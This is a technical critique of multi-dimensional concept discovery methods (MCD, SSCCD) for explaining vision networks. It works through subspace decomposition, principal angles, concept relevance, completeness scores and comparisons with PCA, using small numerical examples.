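The concept subspaces seldom fill feature space. In ResNet50 they span some 220 of the 2,048 dimensions. MCD therefore adds the orthogonal complement C^⊥, which consists of every vector perpendicular to all the concepts. Any feature vector φ should then split as

φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φ^(n_c) + φ^⊥,

where φ^l lies in concept subspace l and φ^⊥ lies in the complement.

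To find the parts, place the basis vectors of all the concepts side by side as the columns of a matrix C. First project φ onto the span of these columns. The remainder is φ^⊥. Next look for the coefficients α that build the projected vector from the columns. If no column is a combination of the others, there is exactly one solution:

α = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀφ.

φ^l is the sum of concept l's basis vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. The matrix CᵀC holds the dot products between all the basis vectors, so the solution accounts for how far the concepts are from orthogonal.

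In a four-dimensional example with axes e₁ to e₄, let concept A be the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂, and concept B the line spanned by (0, 1, 1, 0). Together they span the first three axes, so the complement is the line along e₄. Of these three subspaces, only B has vectors with a nonzero third coordinate, so B's part of φ = (2, 3, 1, 1) is (0, 1, 1, 0). The complement's part is (0, 0, 0, 1), and the remainder, (2, 2, 0, 0), is A's part.

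It is tempting to take a shortcut and project φ onto each concept separately. The projection onto A is (2, 3, 0, 0) and the projection onto B is (0, 2, 2, 0). Both now claim a share of the second coordinate, and the parts no longer add up to φ:

| | Joint split | Separate projections |
|---|---|---|
| Part in A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0) |
| Part in B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 0) |
| Part in the complement | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
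| Sum | (2, 3, 1, 1) | (2, 5, 2, 1) |

Separate projections are correct only if the concepts are orthogonal, in which case CᵀC is the identity matrix and the two columns of the table agree. Vielhaben and colleagues explicitly don't assume that MCD's subspaces are mutually orthogonal. However, *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) extends MCD to SigLIP, a model that encodes images and captions, and uses separate projections on the grounds that MCD does assume this.

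With the joint split, the reading for one concept depends on which others are in the set. If a user drops B from the example, A's part of φ grows from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (2, 3, 0, 0), although neither A nor the image has changed. The reading therefore depends partly on the user, who has some choice over the number of concepts.

### When the split is unique

Pairwise disjoint concept subspaces do not guarantee a unique split, although Vielhaben and colleagues state that the split is unique under that assumption. For example, any two of the lines in a plane along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at the origin. Yet the vector (2, 1) can be split as 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or as (1, 0) + (1, 1). There are infinitely many other splits, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of them.

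Uniqueness requires the subspaces to be independent, so their dimensions can total no more than F. Five concepts in ResNet50 fit easily within this limit. The MCD paper tries up to 30 concepts per class for Swin-T, a vision transformer with 768 channels in its last layer, and these may not all fit. If Swin-T's concepts also averaged 44 dimensions, at most 17 would fit.

Vielhaben and colleagues report in a footnote that their assumption held in all their experiments. If it were violated, they would remove the intersection from both subspaces and treat it as a separate concept. This would not help with the three lines, which have no intersection to remove. The check is also easy to pass, because PCA estimates each basis from noisy samples, and two estimated subspaces will almost never share an exact direction if their dimensions add up to no more than that of feature space. If two concepts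 do share a direction, their estimated subspaces will instead be separated by a very small angle.

### Nearly parallel concepts

At a small angle the split is unique but of little use. Suppose two concepts are lines 10° apart, with unit vectors a and b. Take a feature vector of length 1 in their plane, perpendicular to a. Its split is

φ = 5.76b − 5.67a.

A vector of length 1 has been split into two parts that are each more than five times as long and almost cancel. The reading for the first concept is 5.67, even though the vector is perpendicular to it. Errors grow in the same proportion. Small changes in the basis also change the lengths noticeably. If PCA had put the lines 12° apart, the two lengths would have been 4.8 and 4.7, about a sixth less.

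The longer part has length 1/sin θ when the angle is θ. MCD's concepts within a class are separated by 68° on average, which gives a length of only 1.08. That would be harmless for two lines, but two subspaces with many dimensions have many angles between them, so this average needs closer examination.

For two subspaces A and B, the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other, which figured in the conditions for SSC, is only the first principal angle, θ₁. The second is the smallest angle that remains when the new vector in A has to be perpendicular to the first one chosen there, and likewise in B. This continues until the smaller subspace runs out of dimensions. For vectors of length 1,

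cos θᵢ = max a·b,

with a in A, b in B, and both perpendicular to the earlier choices in their own subspace. If the bases are orthonormal, a program can find all the angles at once by computing the singular values of the matrix of dot products between the two bases. These are the cosines.

The Grassmann distance condenses the angles into one number. SSCCD used the square root of the sum of their squares. That number grows with dimension: it is 3.1 for two orthogonal subspaces of four dimensions and 10.4 for two of 44. MCD corrects this by averaging:

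Δ = √((θ₁² + … + θ_k²)/k),

where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the angles are in radians. Δ is 0 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, and π/2, or about 1.57, if the two are orthogonal.

MCD's average of 68° (1.19 radians) is this Δ. It can be large even when one principal angle is small. For example, the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂ and the plane spanned by e₁ and e₃ share a line, so they aren't disjoint. Their principal angles are 0° and 90°, but Δ is 1.11. With 44 dimensions, a single small angle affects Δ even less. If one angle were 10° and the other 43 were 69°, Δ would still be 1.19.

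ResNet50's feature vectors have no negative entries, so the averages of two groups from the same class probably point in similar directions. If the bases include those averages, a direction in one concept may well be much less than 68° from a direction in the other. Small angles are less likely with centred bases, but these may lose what the members of a group have in common.

Pairwise angles can also fail to show the problem. For example, the lines along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1) are all at least 45° apart, but they lie nearly in one plane, so the unit vector (0, 0, 1) splits into parts of length 10, 10 and 14. The smallest singular value of the whole matrix C is a more reliable check, since no part can be longer than |φ| divided by that value. The MCD paper reports average distances between pairs, which cannot rule out an unstable split.

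In one of Puścian's examples, a picture of an excavator, two concepts add 132 and 129 to a classifier's score for vehicles while two others subtract 89 and 75. Large contributions that cancel like this do not prove that the concepts are nearly parallel. The formula Puścian gives uses a separate projection for each concept, and a projection is never longer than the vector itself, so the cancellation must have another cause.

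Vielhaben and colleagues also tried a variant, MCD-SSC-ortho, that makes the concepts orthogonal. It starts with the subspace that covers most of what the classifier uses for the class, then adds the others one at a time, rotating each to be perpendicular to those already chosen. This removes the instability, but when concepts share a direction, only the first one chosen keeps it. In the four-dimensional example, making B perpendicular to A leaves B with only e₃. This may be why the variant produced one broad concept per class and several that hardly responded to anything.

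### Concept activation maps

To read a new image, MCD passes it through the network, splits the feature vector at each grid cell, and records the length |φ^l| as the activation of concept l there. In the example above, the activations are 2.83 for A and 1.41 for B. The 49 cells of ResNet50's last layer give a 7×7 concept activation map for each concept, and one for the complement.

Vielhaben and colleagues first rescale the feature vectors of each image so that the longest has length 1. This makes maps easier to compare, but it doesn't keep the activations from exceeding 1 unless the concepts are orthogonal. The activations are also lengths, so they have no sign. In the example with lines 10° apart, the first concept's part points opposite to a, but the map would still show the concept as strongly present.

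The map is then enlarged to the size of the image. MCD uses bilinear upsampling, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells, with closer cells weighted more. A pixel midway between a cell at 0.8 and a neighbour at 0.2 gets 0.5. For a 224×224 image, this turns 49 numbers into 50,176 but adds no information, so the smooth edges of a heatmap don't show where the concept ends. Upsampling also ignores the larger area of the image that each cell's values depend on. In the SSCCD paper, Vielhaben and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that maps based on the larger area often overestimate a concept's extent. Grobrügge and colleagues find the upsampled maps ambiguous and block-like because grid cells don't follow the boundaries of objects. HU-MCD instead computes one activation for each segmented region.

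When a user wants only one concept per cell, MCD picks the candidate with the largest activation, and the complement is one of the candidates. If the concepts together have 220 of the 2,048 dimensions, the complement has about 1,830, so a vector in a random direction would have about 89% of its squared length there. Real feature vectors are far from random, but including the complement still makes it harder for a concept to be picked, because the vector's part in that concept has to be longer than its part outside all the concepts.

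An activation map doesn't depend on the classifier's final weights, so it works at any layer and for networks with no classifier. A concept's relevance is a separate quantity that measures its effect on the class score. On the MCD test images, the complement was sometimes active in places where it didn't raise the score.

### The earlier maps, based on angles

SSCCD instead measured the angle between a feature vector and a concept subspace. The cosine of this angle is the length of the vector's projection onto that subspace alone, divided by the length of the vector. For φ = (2, 3, 1, 1), the angle is 21° to A and 43° to B. The angle to one concept doesn't change when the user adds or removes others, and it stays stable when concepts are nearly parallel. But the angles have no meaningful sum, so they can't divide φ among the concepts.

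The two measures also differ for vectors with small activations. The vector (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) has the same angles as φ but one-tenth of the activation. An SSCCD map would mark both places equally, even if the network barely responded at one of them.

Vielhaben and colleagues set a concept's boundary at the median angle between its subspace and the vectors in its group. This avoids an extra setting and adapts to each concept, but it leaves half of the vectors that defined the concept outside the boundary. The MCD figures instead show fixed contours at activations of 0.4 and 0.5.

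### Prototypes

A map shows where a concept is but not what it is, so MCD also finds the concept's prototypes, which are the test images where it is most active. MCD ranks the images by the concept's highest activation in any cell and shows the top few with their maps. For police vans, Vielhaben and colleagues looked at three prototypes per concept and suggested the names "windows/livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tires".

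A single cell is enough to put an image at the top of the list. If the ranking uses the rescaled vectors, as the order of steps in the paper implies, it also measures how strong the concept is relative to the rest of the image, so a dull picture whose only clear feature is a tyre could outrank a sharper picture of a whole van. The three top-ranked images may also all come from the same region of a 44-dimensional subspace. If a shirt concept responded most to bright red shirts, its prototypes would all be red, and a user could easily mistake it for a concept of red shirts.

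## How are the concepts tied to the model's prediction?

A network may detect the street under a police van but barely use it to classify the image. MCD therefore measures both a concept's activation and its relevance, which is the share of the class score that the concept contributes.

### From feature vectors to a class score

MCD can calculate relevance exactly because it works at the last hidden layer, where only two simple steps remain. ResNet50 averages the 49 feature vectors of an image into a single vector φ. It then computes the score for a class as

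φ·w + b,

where w holds one learned weight per channel for that class and b is a constant called the bias.

Both steps are linear, so applying them to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying them to each vector and adding up. Since φ is the sum of its concept parts and the part in the complement,

φ·w = φ¹·w + φ²·w + … + φ^(n_c)·w + φ^⊥·w.

Vielhaben and colleagues define the relevance of concept l as its term in this sum, r^l = φ^l·w. The relevances, including that of the complement, add up to the class score minus the bias. They call this a completeness relation.

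In the four-dimensional example, φ = (2, 3, 1, 1). Suppose the class has the weights w = (1, 0, 2, 1):

| | Part of φ | Activation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2.83 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Complement | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | (2, 3, 1, 1) | – | 5 |

The sum agrees with φ·w = 2 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 5. A is twice as active as B but equally relevant, because half of A's squared length lies in the second channel, whose weight is zero. Unlike activation, relevance can be negative, which means the concept lowers the class score.

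A concept's relevance is also how much the score falls when we subtract the concept's part from φ. In the example, subtracting A's part lowers the score from 5 to 3. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with two others. One starts from zero and adds only the concept's part, and the other multiplies the part by the gradient of the score. The paper proves that all three rules give the same answer when the score is a linear function of the parts plus a constant. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) similarly shows that four common attribution methods reach the best theoretical scores on three measures of faithfulness at this layer. So once the subspaces are fixed, there is little room for dispute about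 how much each one contributes.

The subtraction is still hypothetical, since it can produce a vector that the network never would. For example, φ = (1, 0, 2, 0) has the parts (1, −2, 0, 0) in A and (0, 2, 2, 0) in B. Subtracting B's part leaves (1, −2, 0, 0), which has a negative entry and so cannot occur after a step that sets negative values to zero.

The method applies to any network that ends in an average and a linear classifier, which includes ResNets, Inception networks and Swin transformers. VGG16, which SSCCD used for many of its experiments, doesn't qualify, because further non-linear layers follow its last convolutional layer. Some vision transformers classify from one summary vector instead of an average over the image. We could still split that vector into concept parts, but we couldn't assign their relevances to locations in the image.

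### Relevance heatmaps

We can also calculate relevance at each cell of the grid before the averaging:

r^l_xy = φ^l_xy·w.

The average of these values over the grid is r^l. Suppose an image has only two cells, with the feature vectors (2, 3, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 1). In the second cell, A's part is (0, 2, 0, 0), so A has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 0. B's part is zero, and the complement contributes 1. A, B and the complement each have an average relevance of 1 over the two cells, and the image's score is 3.

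MCD's heatmaps for all the concepts add up to a class activation map, an older kind of heatmap that shows where in an image the evidence for a class lies. The calculation has to use the original feature vectors, not the rescaled ones from the activation maps, or the relevances would not add up to the score. Enlarging the heatmaps to the size of the image preserves the sum over concepts at every pixel, because bilinear upsampling is linear.

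Vielhaben and colleagues show the result for a picture of a police van and a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe (ResNet50v2). The "windows/livery" and "livery" concepts contributed most of the score. The other three concepts also raised it, and only the complement, which mainly covered the background, lowered it.

Across all the test images, the average correlation between the activation maps and the positive parts of the relevance heatmaps was 0.45. Activation is therefore only a rough guide to relevance, and a user who looked only at activation maps could easily misjudge which concepts matter to the prediction.

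### How much of the weight vector the concepts cover

The relevances describe a single image. For a class as a whole, MCD splits the weight vector w instead, in the same way as it splits a feature vector. The part in the complement, w^⊥, is perpendicular to everything in the concepts' joint span, so by Pythagoras' theorem

|w|² = |w − w^⊥|² + |w^⊥|².

The completeness score η is the first term's share of the total:

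η = 1 − |w^⊥|²/|w|².

In the example, |w|² = 1 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 6 and w^⊥ = (0, 0, 0, 1), so η = 5/6. The score η depends only on the concepts' joint span, so dividing that span into different concepts would not change it.

Assigning a share of η to each concept is harder. If the concepts are orthogonal, the shares |w^l|²/|w|² add up to η, again by Pythagoras' theorem. For instance, if we replace B with the line along e₃, the concept parts of w are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). Their shares are 1/6 and 4/6, for a total of 5/6.

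The MCD paper gives the global relevance of a concept as |w^l|/|w|, without the squares, and states that these values add up to η in the orthogonal case. The squares are needed for this to hold. In this example, the values without squares are 0.41 and 0.82, which add up to 1.22 instead of η.

For concepts that aren't orthogonal, even the squared lengths don't add up. With the original B, the weight vector splits into (1, −2, 0, 0) in A, (0, 2, 2, 0) in B and (0, 0, 0, 1) in the complement. The squared lengths are 5, 8 and 1, or 14 in all, although |w|² is only 6. The difference is the cross term, twice the dot product of the first two parts:

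5 + 8 + 1 − 8 = 6.

B alone would have a share of 8/6, or 133%. Grobrügge and colleagues also say that HU-MCD's global relevances add up, but they don't describe any step that would make its concepts orthogonal.

Vielhaben and colleagues do give the formula with the cross terms. They argue that the lengths |w^l| remain informative if one knows the principal angles, because the angle between two parts of w must lie between the smallest and largest principal angles of their subspaces. This is wrong, since A and B have a single principal angle of 45°, but the angle between the two parts of w is 129°. The paper's lower and upper bounds on |w|² would both be 22.9, nearly four times the true value. Principal angles never exceed 90°, so these bounds don't allow for parts more than 90° apart.

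A simple remedy, which neither paper uses, is to define a concept's share as w^l·w/|w|². This is the relevance formula with w in place of φ, divided by |w|². In the example, the shares are 1/6 for A and 4/6 for B. Shares defined this way add up to η at any angle and, like local relevances, can be negative.

### What completeness does and doesn't guarantee

The exact sum is an advantage over methods that only approximate the feature vector. In ICE, for example, the contributions add up to the score of the approximation, which may differ from the network's score. MCD avoids this difference by keeping everything the concepts miss in the complement.

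But the sum would be just as exact with arbitrary concepts. Kůr and colleagues show that it is exact if the parts add up to the original feature vector and the remaining calculation is linear apart from a constant. Neither condition depends on how the subspaces were found. For example, if we arbitrarily replace A with the plane spanned by e₂ and e₄, and B with the line along (1, 0, 1, 0), the relevances are 1 and 4.5, with −0.5 for the complement, and they still add up to 5.

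Vielhaben and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the completeness relation makes their concepts "guaranteed to rely on the actual model reasoning". The relation guarantees only that the contributions add up to the model's output, so showing that the network itself uses the subspaces as units requires other evidence.

The score η is somewhat more informative, because it is usually low for arbitrary subspaces. A random subspace with 220 of the 2,048 dimensions would have an average η of about 0.11, well below MCD's usual target of 0.5. But a high η is easy to get if that is the only goal. A single one-dimensional concept along w has an η of 1. Its relevance is the entire class score, so a user learns nothing about what makes up the score.

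Another limitation is that η depends on the weights and not on the images. In the example, η is 5/6 whatever the network sees. If an image has the feature vector (1, 0, 0, 9), the complement supplies 9 of the 10 points. If the fourth channel never responds to images of the class, the complement supplies nothing. The two quantities are related by a bound:

|r^⊥| ≤ √(1 − η) · |w| · |φ^⊥|.

At η = 0.5, the square root is 0.71, so covering half of w lowers the complement's maximum possible contribution by only 29%. A user should check the complement's actual relevance on a range of images before treating the concepts as a full explanation.

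What a set of concepts leaves out may affect the prediction much less than the worst case suggests. Kůr and colleagues tested five other ways of finding concepts in ResNet-50, including PCA and an SAE but not MCD, on ImageNet images. At the last convolutional layer, replacing the feature vectors with their reconstructions changed the class scores by about a tenth of what the general bound allowed. The missing parts mostly pointed in directions the classifier was not very sensitive to, and errors at different places in the image partly cancelled when averaged.

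Completeness also doesn't make individual relevances stable. In the earlier example with two concepts 10° apart, a feature vector of length 1 split into 5.76b and −5.67a. Suppose w has a weight of 1 along a and 1 perpendicular to it. The class score is then 1, but the relevances are 6.67 for b and −5.67 for a. A user would see strong evidence both for and against the class, although the relevances are large mostly because the angle between the concepts is small.

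Relevance also depends on the baseline. MCD implicitly compares each image with a feature vector of all zeros, which a photograph is unlikely to produce. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) instead measures each concept's contribution relative to a synthetic sample for which the network's prediction is highly uncertain. If such a baseline had the feature vector (1, 1, 0, 1) in the four-dimensional example, A would contribute 1, B would contribute 2 and the complement nothing, whereas MCD's rule gives A and B equal relevance.

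### Measuring completeness by accuracy

The idea of a completeness score for concepts is older than MCD. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how accurately the network could classify images if it had only the concept scores. They take the dot product of each feature vector with each concept direction and set low values to zero. A small network trained for the purpose translates the results back into feature vectors, which then pass through the rest of the original classifier. The completeness score is

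(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance).

If the original network is right 80% of the time, chance is 10% and the concepts allow 66%, the score is 0.56/0.70, or 0.8.

This score can behave very differently from η. In an example from the paper, a model receives several independent coin flips and reports whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the answer, so the score stays at 0 until the last concept is added, which raises it to 1. η describes a single linear step, so it never depends on such combinations.

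The two measures can also give different results in MCD's own setting. Suppose the example has a second class with the weights (1, 0, 2, −1). Both classes have an η of 5/6. If their biases are equal, the class scores differ only by twice the fourth channel, which lies entirely in the complement. If that channel also varies independently of the others, the concepts don't help distinguish the classes, and the accuracy-based score would be 0. η doesn't reflect this because it is calculated for each class separately. To find out why a network predicted one class over another, it is better to decompose the difference between their weight vectors, which here is (0, 0, 0, 2) and has an η of 0.

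The accuracy-based score requires training the translating network, which *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes can take a long time. A sufficiently flexible translator could also use information in the concept scores that the original network ignores, which would make the accuracy-based score too high. MCD's η requires no further training and no labels.

### Relevance at earlier layers

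The relevance formula doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the non-linear steps that follow them leave the class without a single weight vector. The full split into concept parts still preserves all the information in such a layer, but the formula can't divide the class score among those parts.

For example, suppose two concepts have strengths 3 and 2, and the score is their product, 6. Removing either concept reduces the score to 0, so a rule based on removal would give each a relevance of 6, for a total of 12. Adding either concept alone to a baseline of zero leaves the score at 0, so a rule based on addition would give each a relevance of 0. Neither total equals the score, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one rule to the other.

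Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a linear approximation around each image. They did not test this, and Grobrügge and colleagues still left it to future work two years later. It would partly work for a ResNet. The network's non-linear steps only switch values on and off, so for small changes around a given image the score is linear in the feature vectors, plus a constant. But the weights differ between cells and between images, and the constant also differs between images. The relevances would add up to the score minus this varying constant, and η would lose its meaning as a property of the class.

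Kůr and colleagues derived a limit on how far the relevances can miss the total in non-linear cases. It assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but a ResNet's gradient jumps wherever a value switches on or off. The limit is also very loose. It was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error when they put a small non-linear network between the concepts and ResNet-50's classifier. Multiplying each part by the gradient came closest to the correct total, missing it by at most 0.25 on average, compared with up to 4.5 for removing concepts one at a time. The researchers added this non-linear step themselves, so the results may not carry over to a network's own earlier layers.

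### The earlier method, based on image regions

SSCCD avoided the problem by measuring relevance with existing attribution methods, which work for any network. Vielhaben and colleagues first turned each concept map into a mask, which marks the region inside the concept's boundary. They then measured how much that region contributed to the class score, in one of two ways:

- *Integrated Gradients* changes a baseline image into the actual one in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. They used 200 steps, with the average image of the dataset as the baseline, and summed the results over the mask.
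- *PredDiff* replaces the masked region with plausible substitutes and records how much the prediction changes. They used 100 substitutes per region.

For police vans in VGG16, Integrated Gradients gave average relevances of 8.0 for livery, 7.8 for windows, and 3.7 for tyres and underbody, but only 0.5 for street and 0.3 for buildings. In ResNet50, livery and windows formed a single concept with an average relevance of 5.4, while emergency lights had 3.1, tyres 1.2, and two background concepts close to zero. So both networks had learned concepts for the background but made little use of them.

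The two attribution methods ranked the concepts in largely the same order. Vielhaben and colleagues applied each method to both the pixels and the feature vectors, for 42 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in VGG16. The median rank correlations between the four versions were 0.9 or 1.0. With five concepts per class, a rank correlation of 0.9 means that two neighbouring concepts are swapped. The relevance values differed between versions, so the ranking is more reliable than the values.

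However, this relevance belongs to a region of the image, not to a subspace. If two concepts occupy the same place, their masks coincide and they get the same relevance, even if the classifier uses only one of them. Masks can also overlap or leave gaps, so the relevances don't add up to the score. MCD assigns relevance to the concept itself, but this restricts which layers it can use, whereas SSCCD can use any layer.

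### A linear probe on SigLIP

Many newer vision models have no built-in classifier whose weights MCD could split. Puścian's slides on work in progress at Warsaw University of Technology describe training one for SigLIP, which divides an image into 196 patches and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. Puścian clusters 5,000 sampled patches into six concepts, then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen vectors to predict whether a patch overlaps a labelled object, such as an animal or a vehicle. The probe's weights replace w.

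In the clearest example, a concept with a relevance of +423 outlined a dog, while another with −184 covered the background. The vehicle results were less clear. In one picture, the dominant concept (+229) covered the rider's body and not the bike, so Puścian concludes that the probe had learned to recognise a person doing a vehicle activity. Concept relevance should help to expose shortcuts like this, but we can't tell from a few selected pictures how reliably it does so.

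Puścian also finds concepts in SigLIP's text encoder and checks whether they are active for the same image–caption pairs as the image concepts. The correlation is 0.86 for clothing and 0.36 for people, but −0.47 for vehicles.

According to the slides, the relevances add up exactly to the probe's score. But Puścian computes them from separate projections, which in the four-dimensional example would give relevances of 2, 4 and 1, for a total of 7 instead of 5.

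Even with MCD's joint split, the relevances would explain the probe, not SigLIP itself. Puścian lists the probe's bias as an open difficulty. Other difficulties are that noise in the patch vectors affects which concepts the method finds, some concepts are too entangled to interpret, and SigLIP represents whole scenes better than the parts of objects. In the slides, Puścian also questions whether the method is still unsupervised if it relies on class labels.

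## Do several dimensions per concept describe a model better than one?

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff compared subspaces with single directions in both of their papers, mostly by eye in SSCCD and quantitatively in MCD. Their usual baseline is PCA on all the feature vectors of a class, with each principal component treated as a concept. This baseline has only one dimension per concept, but it also doesn't sort the vectors into groups, so either difference could explain any advantage the subspace methods have over it.

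### Varied classes and uniform ones

The contrast between basketball and golden retrievers described in the first section comes from an SSCCD experiment. Vielhaben and colleagues extracted five concepts for each class from the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and compared the concept maps with maps from PCA.

The basketball subspaces covered shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. The fifth subspace didn't respond to any test image, so the figure omits it. PCA's maps were more diffuse, and no component picked out the ball.

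The comparison between PCA and SSCCD wasn't entirely even, because PCA has no groups and so couldn't use SSCCD's median-angle boundary. It needed a separate rule with a chosen factor of 1.2, and a different factor would have widened or narrowed every PCA region.

In an appendix, Vielhaben and colleagues partly separated the effect of grouping from the effect of dimension by keeping the SSCCD groups but reducing each subspace to its first principal component. They tested three varied classes and three uniform ones, and found that single directions have some value if they come from these groups. So part of SSCCD's advantage over PCA probably comes from the grouping and would remain with one dimension per concept.

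The toy network from the first section shows how a second dimension can help. The first component of the shirt group is (2, 1, 1). A red shirt, (2, 2, 0), is 30° from that direction, while the patch (5, 1, 1), which isn't a shirt, is only 19° from it. A map based on the first component would therefore mark the patch more strongly than the red shirt. The red shirt is at 0° to the group's whole plane and the patch is still at 19°, so a map based on the plane would mark the red shirt more strongly.

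The appendix shows only pictures, so it is unclear how often this happens in a real network. A better experiment would keep the groups fixed, retain one, five or twenty components of each, and measure the completeness score η each time, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

The appendices also suggest that five concepts is sometimes too many. For four more classes (trimaran, monastery, Model T and flamingo), Vielhaben and colleagues extracted five concepts per class from both VGG16 and ResNet50. Most are easy to name, such as a flamingo's legs or a trimaran's rigging. But the captions describe six of the 40 as wholly or partly "empty", meaning they either never activated on the test images or formed elongated shapes with no clear content. Five of those six come from ResNet50.

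The choice of layer also affects how specific the concepts are. For police vans, the concepts in ResNet50's second-last block matched parts such as the emergency lights or the tyres. In the final block they were broader, and one covered the whole upper part of the van along with buildings behind it. Vielhaben and colleagues note that the final block's coarser grid may explain some of this. MCD's relevance formula works only at the final block, so MCD misses some of the detail that SSCCD could capture.

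### Faces and vehicles

Vielhaben and colleagues ran two further SSCCD experiments to test whether the subspaces behave as concepts should. In one, they trained a ResNet50 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and extracted concepts from the images labelled "male". The chin had the highest average relevance (1.1), followed by the nose (1.0) and the hair or hairline (0.5). Two background concepts had negative relevance.

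They then looked for the same concepts in images of women. For each image they took the smallest angle between any feature vector and the concept, and divided it by the concept's boundary angle, so that a value below 1 means the concept is present:

| Concept from male images | Average on male images | Average on female images |
|---|---|---|
| Chin | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Nose | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Hair | 0.98 | 1.01 |

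An ordinary heatmap would highlight the nose for both sexes but wouldn't show that the network represents male and female noses differently. Still, the paper's description of these concepts as "highly specific" seems too strong. The averages differ by 0.03 to 0.06, and without a measure of spread we can't tell how much the two sets of images overlap. The boundary of 1 is also just the median of a group, so a value slightly above or below it means little.

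In the vehicle experiment, Vielhaben and colleagues compared 20 concepts from VGG16, four for each of four classes (beach wagon, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck) and four from all the classes pooled. They named the concepts by looking at them, then sorted them by Grassmann distance from the trailer truck's wheel concept. Wheel concepts from different classes formed one group, and background concepts formed another.

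The four wheel concepts nearest to the trailer truck's produced almost indistinguishable maps when applied to random images from other classes. Concepts for windows and streets gave similar results.

This is good evidence that SSC finds something stable, because the concept names played no part in the sorting and the network's wheel region came out nearly the same whether the images were of one class or several. However, SSCCD's version of the Grassmann distance grows with the number of dimensions, so concepts with few dimensions appear closer to all others.

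The paper adds that such transfer is usually impossible with one-dimensional concepts, but it doesn't test this. A user can apply a single direction to images of another class, as TCAV routinely does. Neither the face experiment nor the vehicle experiment includes a one-dimensional baseline, so the results support the subspaces but don't show that one direction would do worse.

### Fewer concepts, but not fewer dimensions

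Vielhaben and colleagues measured the advantage for MCD by raising the number of concepts in each method until η reached 0.5. They call an explanation concise if it needs few concepts to reach that value. They used ResNet50v2 and ten ImageNet classes that roughly match those of CIFAR10, a small standard dataset: airliner, beach wagon, hummingbird, Siamese cat, ox, golden retriever, tailed frog, zebra, container ship and police van.

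The table gives their averages, with two columns added. One is the number of concepts times their dimension, and the other is the η expected from a random subspace of that total size.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | η of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 | 0.10 |
| k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 202 | 0.10 |
| PCA directions | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 | 0.07 |

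The paper's main argument for using several dimensions per concept is that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as SSC. But PCA needs about 30% fewer dimensions in total. The totals for SSC and k-means are approximate because each is the product of two averages. SSC may also overshoot the target slightly, because it adds a whole concept at a time while PCA adds one dimension. Even so, SSC gives a user fewer concepts to read without reducing the amount of feature space behind them.

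The random baseline for η is D/F, the expected value for a random subspace with D dimensions. In any orthonormal basis of feature space, the squared coordinates of w add up to |w|². If the basis is random, each squared coordinate accounts for 1/F of that total on average, so D of them account for D/F. For 212 of 2,048 dimensions, the baseline is 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

All three methods do far better than chance. SSC covers about five times as much of the weight vector as a random subspace of its size, and PCA about seven times as much. Adding a direction can never lower η, so PCA would cover more than half of the weight vector if it used 212 directions. For a given number of dimensions, plain PCA therefore covers more than SSC.

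Five concepts may be no easier to read than 147, depending on what they contain. We could sort the 147 PCA directions into five arbitrary bundles of about 29 and report five concepts with the same η of 0.5. The count would fall even if the directions in a bundle had nothing to do with one another. SSC's bundles therefore need some further justification, such as being recognisable, but Grobrügge and colleagues later found that people had trouble telling MCD's concepts apart.

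The factor of 30 also depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ResNet50's last feature vectors from a limited number of directions and had the network classify the results, with five candidate classes per image. Accuracy fell by only 2–5% with 30 or more directions, whether they came from PCA or non-negative matrix factorisation. So a few dozen directions can be enough to reproduce most predictions, although 147 directions cover only half of the weight vector in MCD's experiment.

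The two experiments used differently trained networks, which may account for part of the gap. Another part may arise because η does not reflect which directions the images use.

### Was PCA the right rival?

PCA is a convenient baseline because it gives the same kind of output as MCD, but it isn't the strongest one-dimensional method. The MCD paper labels it "ICE/MCD-PCA", after the method of Zhang and colleagues, who recommend non-negative matrix factorisation instead because people found PCA's concepts hard to interpret. In a test with ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants correctly matched a highlighted region in an image to one of five concepts 74.4% of the time with non-negative factorisation and 37.8% with PCA.

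PCA directions are one-dimensional and must also be orthogonal, so a comparison with PCA can't show which restriction makes it perform worse. Non-negative factorisation also gives one-dimensional directions, but they don't have to be orthogonal, so it would have been the natural choice for testing the effect of dimension alone. ACE is the only method of this kind in the MCD experiments, and Vielhaben and colleagues couldn't calculate η for it.

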